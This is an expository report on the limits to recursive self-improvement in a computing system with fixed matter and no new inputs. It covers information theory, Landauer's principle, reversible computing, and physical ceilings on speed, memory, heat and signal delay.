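# Limits to self-improvement in a bounded computing system with no new inputs

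## What is held fixed, and what counts as improvement

A computing system improves itself when it changes its own hardware, programs or stored knowledge and afterwards performs better by some stated measure. Most writing on self-improving machines assumes that the machine also gains chips, electricity and data. The limits are clearest once this growth has ended, when a machine, or a whole civilisation of software, has all the matter it will ever have and receives no further information about the world. It can still run faster, rearrange its parts, find better methods and think longer about what it already knows. But physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. Some problems cannot be solved by any program, and others require too much computation. The system also cannot work out facts on which its records have no bearing.

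Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and its successor could do the same. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term broadly, for everything from human engineers with a little AI help to a system that rewrites itself alone, and it includes cases where the gains soon fade. In some models, capability rises to infinity in a finite time. According to the same paper, perhaps nobody in the field expects that to happen, since real growth would probably reach some conceptual or practical limit. A system that can neither expand nor observe is a good case for studying such limits.

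### Two sealed systems

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, describes a small sealed system containing an agent that reads and writes mathematics and a proof checker such as Lean, a program that tests every step of a formal proof. The agent has a stock of theorems and conjectures and earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the stock. It also builds a collection, empty at the start, of lemmas, which are intermediate results it formulates itself and can reuse. The system receives no other input. In Schaul's scenario, the agent learns to break hard statements into easier ones, the lemmas accumulate, and the proved results eventually include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. An outside observer checks only whether that proof has appeared and does not feed the verdict back into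 the system.

The second system is much larger. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers a society of software minds that turns the matter around it into computers. The society must stop expanding once it has used up all the convertible matter within reach, whether that is a planet, a galaxy or the accessible universe. If it has done so and its telescopes have nothing more to record, the society as a whole is in the same position as the sealed prover, even though its trillions of minds may still be arguing, proving theorems and rebuilding their own hardware.

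The system is bounded, meaning that it has a fixed amount of matter in a fixed volume and therefore a finite number of distinguishable states. It is also closed, meaning that it receives no new information from outside. A system can meet one condition without the other. A data centre that has filled its site is bounded, but it isn't closed if it keeps its internet connection. A sealed program that could go on renting servers is closed but not bounded. The system's fixed inputs are everything it holds when it is closed (data, programs, axioms, goals).

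Schaul's definition of a closed system is stricter and allows no inputs or outputs of any kind. A physical computer would not run for long under that definition, so from here on this report uses a version that lets power in and heat out. This is close to the usage in thermodynamics, where a closed system exchanges energy with its surroundings but not matter. However, the system must not get information from its power supply. For example, a system powered by sunlight would no longer be closed if it analysed the light's spectrum, because the spectrum carries information about the sun.

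The hardware is a smaller loophole, because a system made of matter can experiment on that matter. It could time the decay of atoms in its own walls and learn a law of physics that also holds elsewhere. Hutter's example of software minds shows how to close this loophole. If they live in a simulation cut off from the outside and know its rules, they don't need to search for a theory of everything because they already have it. In the cleanest version of the closed system, the system also knows the rules governing its own parts from the start.

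### Measuring what a system holds

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit (Shannon, 1948, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*). N such devices can store N bits and have 2^N possible states. This number is finite but can be enormous. Ten devices have 1,024 possible states, and three hundred have about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

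Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Shannon's formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out, such as "print 01 500000 times". Programs are stored as strings of bits, so a computer can inspect and rewrite its own programs. The example above has 21 characters, or 168 bits at eight bits per character, and it prints a million digits.

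The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. In a language that accepts the line above, the million alternating digits have a complexity of at most 168 bits. A million digits from a fair coin will almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, since no program can do much better than quote them in full. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Unlike entropy, which describes the probabilities of a source's possible outputs, Kolmogorov complexity describes a single object, however it was produced.

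Neither quantity is the same as knowledge. Hutter mentions a library of every possible book, which has no information content because a few lines of code could print all of it. Specifying one typical book from that library takes about as many bits as the book contains. A sealed civilisation could therefore keep filling its memory with new books without gaining any knowledge.

### What noise adds

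A closed system may contain a source of noise, such as a circuit that turns the thermal jitter of electrons into random digits. If it doesn't, an observer who knows its starting state and programs can predict everything it does. Shannon proved that a finite machine driven by a source of symbols puts out no more entropy per unit of time than it takes in, and a sealed machine takes in none. A noise source adds entropy every second, and if the machine stores the digits, the Kolmogorov complexity of its memory also rises.

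Random digits that the system generates itself, however, give it no information about the outside world. Suppose that at the moment of closure the system put the chance that a certain distant star had already exploded at one half, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If it then tosses a thousand fair coins, it has a thousand new bits in memory, but its uncertainty about the star is still exactly 1 bit, because the odds for the coins are the same whether or not the star has exploded. Shannon also showed the general rule that learning x reduces the uncertainty about y on average, unless the two are independent, in which case the uncertainty stays the same.

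Randomness still lets a program sample from a set of candidates too large to list, or escape a local optimum in a search. Another part of the system must then determine which of the resulting candidates are good.

### Four things that can improve

Speed, usable memory, algorithms and knowledge can each improve without the others. Speed is the number of operations per second. A chess program moved to a chip twice as fast will find the same move in half the time. Hutter leans towards saying that the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is not more intelligent for being faster, although he concedes that the boundary is hard to draw. Many programs, however, choose better moves when they have time for more steps.

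Usable memory is the number of bits that the system can reliably store and retrieve. With more of it, the chess program can keep a table of positions it has already analysed instead of analysing them again. The system could gain memory without gaining matter by learning to store each bit in fewer atoms or by wasting less space. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is about 50 per cent redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters. A sealed machine with a large library of English text could therefore free roughly half the space the library takes up without losing any information.

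An algorithm is a method for solving a class of problems, and a better one reaches the same answer in fewer steps. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a program that reads from the top needs half a million checks on average. A program that checks the middle of the list and discards the wrong half each time needs at most twenty. Economists' models of AI research include this kind of gain. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the equation as L = C × A, where L is the effective amount of AI labour, C is the computing power devoted to research, and A is the efficiency of the software. The models treat C as roughly constant on the assumption that A grows much faster, so doubling A is like doubling the workforce. Such a model describes, as the paper notes, an explosion of efficiency or of labour, but it doesn't show whether any single worker becomes more intelligent.

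Knowledge is what the system can correctly state or predict. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but finding it by searching every line of play to its end would take far too long. A sealed machine could therefore keep learning about chess for a very long time without new data, discovering that one endgame is a draw and that another is a win in ninety moves. It could never discover who won a tournament played after it was sealed.

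These gains can lead to one another. A new theorem may yield a faster algorithm, and a table in memory saves time. They can also conflict. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) warns that a general-purpose system may get better in one domain and worse in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement. The measure of improvement therefore needs to be stated. Yampolskiy also distinguishes degrees of self-change. A computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape detection modifies itself without improving. A program that tunes its own settings does improve itself, usually with diminishing returns. Recursive improvement requires that the system also become better at improving itself. On this account, buying more memory of a familiar type does not qualify, but engineering a faster type does.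 A bounded system cannot buy anything, so only the second option is open to it.

### Inward and outward explosions

Hutter distinguishes two kinds of runaway growth in computing by the source of the extra capacity. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers of a fixed efficiency, and the expansion can be no faster than light. In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays fixed while the computers made from it improve, until the matter becomes computronium, the best computer that physics allows. Present-day technology does both, since computers become more numerous and faster each year. A bounded system can undergo only an inward explosion, which a civilisation can begin or continue once it has run out of new matter.

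What the inhabitants would notice depends on how the new capacity is used. If it speeds up the whole virtual world evenly, they notice no change, because their thoughts and the events around them speed up by the same factor. They would see the outside world slow down if they could observe it, but in a closed system they cannot. An even speed-up matters only if the system has an external deadline, such as the eventual failure of its power supply.

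If the capacity goes into additional minds instead, no individual gets faster or smarter. The society may produce more inventions per year, although Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

In the remaining case, a mind speeds up but its surroundings do not. It receives less information per thought but has more time to consider what it has, so its decisions are better reasoned but less well informed. Hutter expects a gain from this, and suspects, with less confidence, that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a limited amount of information. A closed system is the extreme version of this case, since its surroundings never change and it has unlimited time to reflect. Hutter does not settle how much that reflection would yield, though he calls an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources implausible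 even with better algorithms.

An outsider might have trouble judging the outcome. Schaul lets the observer copy the agent and give the copy tasks to do. Hutter thinks that people outside an inward explosion would soon lose the ability to follow it. They could record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but the lag would keep growing, and well-compressed data looks like random noise. The two views are compatible if the observer picks a measure that takes little computation to check. For example, a modest computer can check whether the system has produced a valid proof of a particular theorem, however strange the system is.

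### Open systems and the closed case

Real systems are seldom closed, and Schaul's imaginary prover can now be compared with a real proof of its target, the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. The proof used no experiment or new observation of nature. The library's only direct dependency is Mathlib, the shared collection of mathematics already formalised in Lean, so the theorem was implicit in what mathematicians had long accepted.

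Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, produced the proof with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a press account of months of repeated, expert-guided work. The case shows that a result this deep can follow from a fixed set of axioms. But every hint from an expert is information from outside the machine, so it remains open whether a sealed machine would have found the proof alone. Yampolskiy had listed the wider question of whether recursive self-improvement can happen in an isolated system at all as one that needs an answer, partly because isolation is also a way to keep such a system safe.

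Studying a closed system helps explain open ones because it separates the effects of computing time from those of new information. When an ordinary AI system improves over a year, it has had more computing time and also more data, corrections and advice, so it is difficult to tell which of them caused the improvement. A sealed system can improve only through further computation. An open system with the same hardware and starting knowledge can achieve anything a sealed one can, since it can ignore its inputs. Physical limits on speed and memory apply equally to both, but an open system may need only one suitable observation to remove its ignorance of the outside world.

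## Physical ceilings on speed, memory and energy per operation

A closed system with no new matter can still get more computing from each kilogram it has. How much more depends on how fast matter can change state, how many bits it can hold and how much heat it gives off. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculated the limits on speed and memory for a hypothetical one-kilogram, one-litre computer, nicknamed the ultimate laptop. He used only constants of nature, such as the speed of light and Planck's constant, so the results are ceilings for any technology rather than forecasts.

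### How energy limits speed

A computer works by moving from one state to another, and a step counts only if a measurement could distinguish the new state from the old one with certainty. Physicists call two such quantum states orthogonal. The Margolus-Levitin theorem sets a minimum time of πħ/2E for a system to move to an orthogonal state, where E is the system's average energy above the lowest energy it can have, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds.

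The proof starts with a quantum state written as a combination of components with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Over a time t, each component's phase turns through an angle xᵢ = Eᵢt/ħ. The new state is orthogonal to the old one when Σ pᵢ cos xᵢ and Σ pᵢ sin xᵢ are both zero. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). When we apply this inequality to each xᵢ, multiply by pᵢ and add up the components, the cosine and sine terms vanish, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, where E is the average energy. Therefore t ≥ πħ/2E.

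A single quantum bit can reach this limit. If it is an equal combination of a component with energy 0 and one with energy 2E, the phase of the second component turns through half a circle in a time πħ/2E, which flips the bit from 0 to 1. Quantum computers based on nuclear magnetic resonance, which store bits in the spins of atomic nuclei, already flip them as fast as the limit allows for the small energies involved.

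A system with energy E can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes per second. Lloyd applies the formula to all the energy in a kilogram, E = mc², or about 9 × 10^16 joules, and gets a ceiling of about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the energy among a million gates (the parts that carry out single logical operations) doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs a million times slower. Ordinary computers are far below the ceiling because nearly all their energy stays in the mass of their atoms.

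### Jordan's objection

The theorem limits how often a system can change to a new orthogonal state. To turn this into a limit on computing, Lloyd and many others assumed that every logical operation needs one such change. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that a quantum computer does not need one for every operation.

Jordan's machine has a set of working qubits and a clock, which is a row of numbered positions. Each time the clock moves forward one position, one gate of the program acts on the working qubits. Jordan spreads the clock into a broad wave that covers about G positions at once, where G is the number of gates in the program, and lets the wave travel along the row. Gates that do nothing pad both ends of the row, so the wave starts before the first real gate and finishes after the last. During the program, the machine is in a superposition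 of many stages, and its state overlaps heavily with its state a moment earlier. The whole run passes through only about three orthogonal states, however long the program is.

A broad wave also has little energy. In the basic version, the average energy falls as 1/G² while the number of gates per second falls only as 1/G, so the ratio of speed to energy grows with G without limit. The timing of each gate is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, which keeps the gates in order. In one worked example, a measurement at the end gives the finished answer with probability at least 88 per cent.

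The Margolus-Levitin theorem still holds, and it applies in full to any machine that leaves a readable record of each step, since each new record is a new distinguishable state. But energy alone does not impose Lloyd's ceiling on a quantum program that delivers only a final answer.

Jordan's machine saves energy but does not reach unlimited speed. To run ever faster on a fixed amount of energy, it would need interactions between qubits that grow stronger in proportion to G or G². Jordan leaves open whether interactions of limited strength could do the same, and whether such a machine could withstand noise. The simplest clock also uses about one qubit per gate, so a bounded system could not lengthen it forever. More compact clocks require interactions among more qubits at once.

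Jordan expects a speed limit to return once the calculation includes the spacing of the qubits and the speed of signals. A gate on two neighbouring qubits takes at least as long as a signal takes to cross the gap between them. If a litre holds 10^25 qubits, one per atom, neighbours are about 5 × 10^-10 metres apart and light crosses the gap in about 1.5 × 10^-18 seconds. The litre can then perform at most about 3 × 10^42 two-qubit gates a second. This figure does not depend on energy, and it is a hundred million times lower than Lloyd's. It would rise if the system could pack its qubits more densely than atoms.

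### How entropy limits memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits. Its thermodynamic entropy is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so its memory in bits is S/(k ln 2). The maximum memory can therefore be found by calculating the maximum entropy for the available energy and volume.

Lloyd estimates the memory capacity of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer by treating all its mass as if it had turned into light. Light at temperature T in a volume V has an energy of π²V(kT)⁴/15ħ³c³. For 9 × 10^16 joules in a litre, the temperature is about 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, and Lloyd compares the memory in this state to a thermonuclear explosion. The entropy of the light is 4E/3T, about 2 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, and dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. Including other particles would change little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the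 result only tenfold. With all of this memory in use, each bit could flip about 10^19 times a second.

The Bekenstein bound is a more general limit that depends only on a body's energy E and radius R, and it caps the body's entropy at 2πkRE/ħc. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this allows about 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times the thermodynamic count.

The thermodynamic count is the tighter of the two because it is based on what could actually fill the litre. If all the system's energy went into photons of the longest wavelength that fits, there would be about 10^40 of them. But only a handful of wave patterns that long fit into a litre, and photons in the same pattern are identical, so the possible arrangements would encode only hundreds of bits. Shorter wavelengths allow many more patterns but fewer photons, and the best compromise gives Lloyd's 10^31 bits.

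Matter reaches the Bekenstein bound only when it collapses into a black hole, which for a kilogram happens at a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. At that radius the bound is 3.8 × 10^16 bits. The maximum speed is still 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, because the energy is the same. Compression therefore reduces memory but shortens the distance signals travel. A signal takes about 10^10 times as long to cross the litre-sized computer as a bit takes to flip, while in the black hole the two times are about equal.

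A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations, so it would be of little use to a system meant to keep computing. Physicists do not yet have the theory of quantum gravity needed to determine whether anyone could program it or read its output from the radiation.

### The price of erasing a bit

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. This is because the laws of motion never merge two different states into one. Resetting an unknown bit to 0 merges its two possible values, so the difference between them has to be preserved somewhere else, usually in the motion of the surrounding molecules. This adds at least k ln 2 to the entropy of the surroundings. Multiplying this entropy by T gives the minimum heat.

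Erasing one bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature, takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-23 joules, one hundredth as much. Computing at 3 K saves energy at this limit only if the surroundings are cold too. In a room at 300 K, even a perfect refrigerator releases 100 joules for every joule it removes at 3 K, which brings the total energy per bit back to the room-temperature minimum.

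*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bit that operated close to the minimum energy for erasure, kT ln 2, at 4.2 K. The bit was a vortex, a tiny whirl of current around a thread of magnetic field in a superconductor, which could sit in either of two neighbouring hollows. The researchers pushed it back and forth with an alternating current and calculated the work from the lag in its motion. At low frequencies the work per cycle fell below kT ln 2, but this did not violate Landauer's principle, because the vortex was also hopping at random and could not hold a bit. In their simulations of a working memory, erasure took about 5 times the minimum energy at 150 kilohertz, and they expect about 10 times at 250 megahertz. Amir (2026) reports in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration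 cancels a considerable part of the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

Landauer's minimum applies to infinitely slow erasure, and faster erasure takes more work. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, measured the extra work with a small vibrating beam whose tip can rest on either side of a midpoint. The group had earlier come within 1 per cent of the limit in slow runs lasting about 200 vibrations. For somewhat faster erasures, the average work is kT(ln 2 + B/τ), where τ is the duration and B is about four vibration periods. An erasure that lasts ten periods takes about 1.1 kT, or 60 per cent more than the minimum. Below about two periods the formula fails, because heat has no time to leave the beam. A neural network produced ways of moving the beam that cut the work of a one-period erasure to a quarter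 of what the standard method needs, although nobody has proved that these are the best possible.

The energy needed to erase a bit also depends on how much control a device has over its own memory. *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares an eraser that can reshape a bit's energy landscape at will with one that can only tilt it and change the barrier's height. For very fast erasures that must almost never fail, the restricted eraser uses twice as much energy because it has to move the bit's whole probability distribution, while the other moves only the half on the wrong side.

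None of this rules out fast erasure by small devices, because B depends on how long a bit takes to drift between its two positions. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) reviews a model in which a single electron-like particle, strongly coupled to its surroundings, stores the bit. In that model, the time that sets the extra energy use is about 2.6 ħ/kT, or 7 × 10^-14 seconds at room temperature. According to *Thermodynamics of Speed and Efficiency with Quantum Feedback* (2026), a feedback device, which measures the bit and reacts, can in principle reduce the extra energy use to zero in a finite time. The calculation leaves out the energy that the detector uses, but in a closed system the detector is part of the machine, so its energy use counts too.

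### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for operations that lose no information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. It loses no information, because applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and with other fixed inputs, Toffoli gates can perform every other logical operation. A computer built from them can run any program without erasing anything.

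Landauer considered a machine that never deletes anything but, as Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts, gave up on the idea because the leftover bits from its calculations would soon fill its memory. In 1973 his IBM colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem. Bennett's machine runs the program forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backward, which returns all the leftover bits to their starting values.

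Running backward doubles the time, and the machine still needs room for its records until it has finished. In 1989 Bennett described a method that uses less memory but takes more time. If a program has 1,024 segments, a machine that stores a checkpoint after every segment needs room for 1,024 checkpoints and makes 2,048 segment runs, half of them backward. Bennett's method computes the midpoint, continues from there to the end, and then reruns the first half backward to clear the midpoint. It handles each half the same way, then each quarter, and so on. Every doubling of the program's length triples the number of segment runs but adds only one checkpoint. For 1,024 segments, including the final run backward, the machine needs room for 11 checkpoints but makes 118,098 segment runs, about 58 times as many as when it stores a checkpoint after every segment.

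A bounded system can avoid the heat of erasure by keeping its old answers, but its memory is fixed and each stored answer leaves less blank space. It can clear an old answer without generating heat if it still has the inputs and reruns the program to cancel the answer. Otherwise, erasing the answer releases at least the amount of heat set by Landauer's limit.

Electronic circuits also have to run slowly to save energy. CMOS, the technology of nearly all present chips, charges a wire or transistor of capacitance C by applying the full voltage V at once. Each such transition turns ½CV² of energy into heat, however long it takes. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually and then returns the charge to the power supply. *RENESIS* (Thornton, 2026) gives the loss as (RC/t)CV², where R is the resistance and t, the duration of the ramp, is much longer than RC. Slowing such a circuit tenfold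 cuts its energy per operation to a tenth and its power to a hundredth. But the energy lost to leakage through the transistors grows with t, so beyond a certain point going slower wastes more energy than it saves.

Thornton explains why erasing information already matters in present-day engineering, even though CMOS switching uses about a million times Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2. An adiabatic circuit can recover the charge on a wire only if it can undo the computation that put it there. If the circuit erases the information instead, it loses the full switching energy. Reversible logic avoids this loss, but it needs extra lines and steps to undo its work, and most designs use about twice as many transistors.

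Energy savings in practice are still modest. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing that combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, called adiabatic computing "a slow process". Packing the cooler chips closer together can make up for the lost speed, but it costs more.

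### Why errors still make heat

Even a perfectly reversible program runs on hardware that makes mistakes. Error-correcting codes store data redundantly, so the machine can find a flipped bit by comparing it with others. The machine records the result in memory, and because noise caused the flip, running the program backward cannot clear that record. The machine has to erase it, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit.

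At its temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, Lloyd's laptop could radiate away about 7 × 10^40 bits a second, so it would overheat if more than about one operation in 10^10 went wrong. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd concludes that such a machine would have to run below its maximum speed.

Cooler machines have the same problem. A kilogram of ordinary matter performing 10^40 operations a second at 300 K, with the same error rate, would give off about 3 gigawatts from error correction alone. To stay below a kilowatt, it could make no more than about one error in 3 × 10^16 operations. The heat a body produces depends on this error rate and the design of its logic, while the heat it can shed depends on its size and surface.

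### What real materials allow

The ultimate laptop is a ball of light under perfect control, and nobody knows how to build one. A system that must stay made of atoms has much lower ceilings. The table compares the two. The figures for a kilogram are Lloyd's, and the energy estimates come from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025) and *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

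| | Known physics | Ordinary matter or buildable chips |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, 1 kg | 5.4 × 10^50 | about 10^40, with one bit per atomic nucleus |
| Memory, 1 kg in 1 litre | 2.1 × 10^31 bits | about 10^25 bits |
| Energy at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 J per erased bit | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J per transistor switch |
| 8-bit FLOP per joule, without reversible computing | 3 × 10^19 | about 10^15 in CMOS |

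In ordinary matter, memory falls short of its physical ceiling by a factor of about two million, and speed by a factor of about 50 billion. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, and laboratories have already stored information on individual nuclei. DNA can store almost as much. Each letter is one of four and so holds two bits, which gives about 4 × 10^24 bits per kilogram of single strands. Accessing the information is harder than storing it. Reading 10^23 bits through a single channel at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years, so such a memory needs an enormous number of parallel channels.

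The speed in the table assumes that the electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carry out the logic, which allows about 10^15 operations per bit per second. Gravity may lower the limits further. In *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, Gambini, Porto and Pullin derive bounds for the ultimate laptop that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for parallel computation and a billion times tighter for serial computation. Their limit for a computer made of atomic nuclei working serially is 10^39 operations per second, so the correction makes little difference to any machine that might be built.

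Switches cannot run reliably at Landauer's minimum, because heat makes them flip by accident. The chance that thermal noise carries a bit over an energy barrier falls off as e^(−E/kT), where E is now the height of the barrier. For a barrier of kT ln 2 the chance is one half on each attempt, and for 40 kT it is about 4 × 10^-18. A conventional transistor turns this barrier energy into heat each time it switches. Wires also use energy. Their capacitance is about 2 picofarads per centimetre however small the transistors become, and charging them probably accounts for most of the energy that chips now use. Taking both transistors and wires into account, Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling for CMOS of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, which they consider uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction. The estimate excludes reversible designs.

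Fridman and colleagues report that experimenters have approached or reached Landauer's limit in several systems, including single-molecule magnets. But these experiments erase one bit under laboratory control, and a processor would also need wiring, timing and error correction for billions of bits.

Forethought's higher figure starts from the roughly 3 × 10^20 bits that a joule can erase at room temperature. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers into one 8-bit result loses 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Ten bits is a low estimate, because a multiplier consists of many small gates that each lose information. Ho and colleagues count at least 30 transistor switches even for a 4-bit operation. A circuit that erased only 10 bits would have to undo most of its intermediate work, so it would already be largely reversible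 inside.

Forethought puts the chips of early 2025 at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit it uses. That figure is reasonable for low-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, managed about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits. If energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as Ho and colleagues assume, this corresponds to about 6 × 10^12 at 8 bits. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM announced a manufacturing process in June 2026 that is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than its 2021 predecessor and could reach the market within five years. An improvement of that size would narrow the gap by less than a quarter of one order of magnitude.

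By the same rule, the CMOS ceiling at 8 bits is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Better versions of present chips could therefore provide about 2 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude. The other 4.5 or so would need switches and connections that nobody has yet built into a processor, and any gain beyond the 6.5 would need fully reversible computing.

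## How signal delay and heat limit size

The limits for a single kilogram do not simply add up in a system of many kilograms, because its parts have to exchange results and shed heat. Exchanging results takes longer the farther apart the parts are, and shedding heat gets harder the more tightly they are packed. A fixed stock of matter therefore cannot be both fully used and tightly coordinated. If it is compact, some of it has to stay idle or run slowly, and if it is spread out, its parts wait longer for each other's results.

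### Why larger systems need slower clocks

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, compares designs by a ratio S:

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time)

The length is the distance across the system, and the cycle time is the time one part takes per step, so S is the number of steps a part completes while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, and its cells take about a millisecond per cycle, so S is about 1. In a later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg gives a ratio of about 0.3 for a chip with a one-nanosecond cycle.

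Signal delay already limits fast chips. At 5 gigahertz, a cycle lasts 0.2 nanoseconds, and light travels 6 centimetres in that time. Signals in wires are slower, and Markov (2014) reported in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that they could no longer cross an entire chip in one cycle.

A "Jupiter brain" is a computer as large as a planet. If its radius is 6,000 kilometres, light needs 2R/c = 0.04 seconds to cross it, so its parts can stay synchronized at no more than 25 cycles a second, or half that if every cycle requires a reply. Parts with a one-nanosecond cycle would complete 40 million cycles while one signal crossed the computer. For the whole machine to stay synchronized at that speed, its radius could be at most 15 centimetres.

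Adding processors does not remove the delay. Markov highlights a 1988 result by Fisher about computations that take a single processor T steps. In t steps, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t, and in three dimensions there are about t³ of them. Together they can perform about t⁴ operations in t steps, so t must be at least about T^(1/4). A computation of 10^24 steps would still take at least about a million steps on an unlimited number of processors. On a flat chip, the exponent is 1/3 and the minimum is about 100 million steps.

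Some important tasks can run in the minimum time that signal delay allows for their layout. The n² numbers in an n-by-n matrix fill a block whose width grows as n^(2/3), and *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) gives a way to multiply two such matrices in time proportional to that width. In an abstract model that ignores distance, the time grows only as log n. When n is a million, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and log₂ n is about 20. The method's constant factors are much larger than those of existing programs, so its value is mainly theoretical.

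### The largest sphere that can cool itself

In empty space a system can lose heat only by radiation. A surface at temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. A sphere of radius R that produces P watts in every cubic metre generates (4/3)πR³P watts and can radiate 4πR²σT⁴. The two are equal when

R = 3σT⁴/P

A larger sphere gets hotter than T because volume grows faster than surface area. The formula assumes that heat spreads easily through the interior and that almost no radiation arrives from outside.

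Sandberg's essay calculates this for two power densities at 3,600 K, roughly the melting point of matter made of molecules. The table adds two lower temperatures.

| Largest radius | 300 K | 600 K | 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-like matter, 10^8 W per cubic metre | 14 micrometres | 0.2 millimetres | 29 centimetres |
| Brain-like matter, 1.43 × 10^4 W per cubic metre | 10 centimetres | 1.5 metres | 2 kilometres |

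The right-hand column is based on very generous assumptions. Sandberg's 1999 paper cites simulations in which molecular gears may begin to fail at 600 to 1,000 K. Real chips at room temperature can be much larger than 14 micrometres only because air or liquid carries their heat to something with more surface area.

Even with cooling, heat can keep part of a chip idle. Markov describes how transistors shrank faster than their power use fell, so designers had to leave some switched off at any given moment. Engineers call the unused part dark silicon.

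### More computation from slower parts

The power an adiabatic circuit uses is proportional to the square of its speed, and *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) derives the same relation for nearly reversible machines in general. The heat per operation multiplied by the time per operation cannot fall below a minimum that depends on the system's energy. Dividing the machine into many separate parts does not avoid this bound.

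A computer that runs more slowly can be larger because it produces less heat per cubic metre. In his essay, Sandberg considers logic made of quantum dots, tiny structures that confine single electrons, which produces about 62,000 watts per cubic metre at full speed. A sphere of it at 3,600 K can have a radius of about 470 metres. At about 3 per cent of full speed, the heat per cubic metre drops to a thousandth and the radius can grow to 470 kilometres. The larger sphere has a billion times the volume and each cubic metre does 3 per cent as much work, so the sphere does about 30 million times as much work in total.

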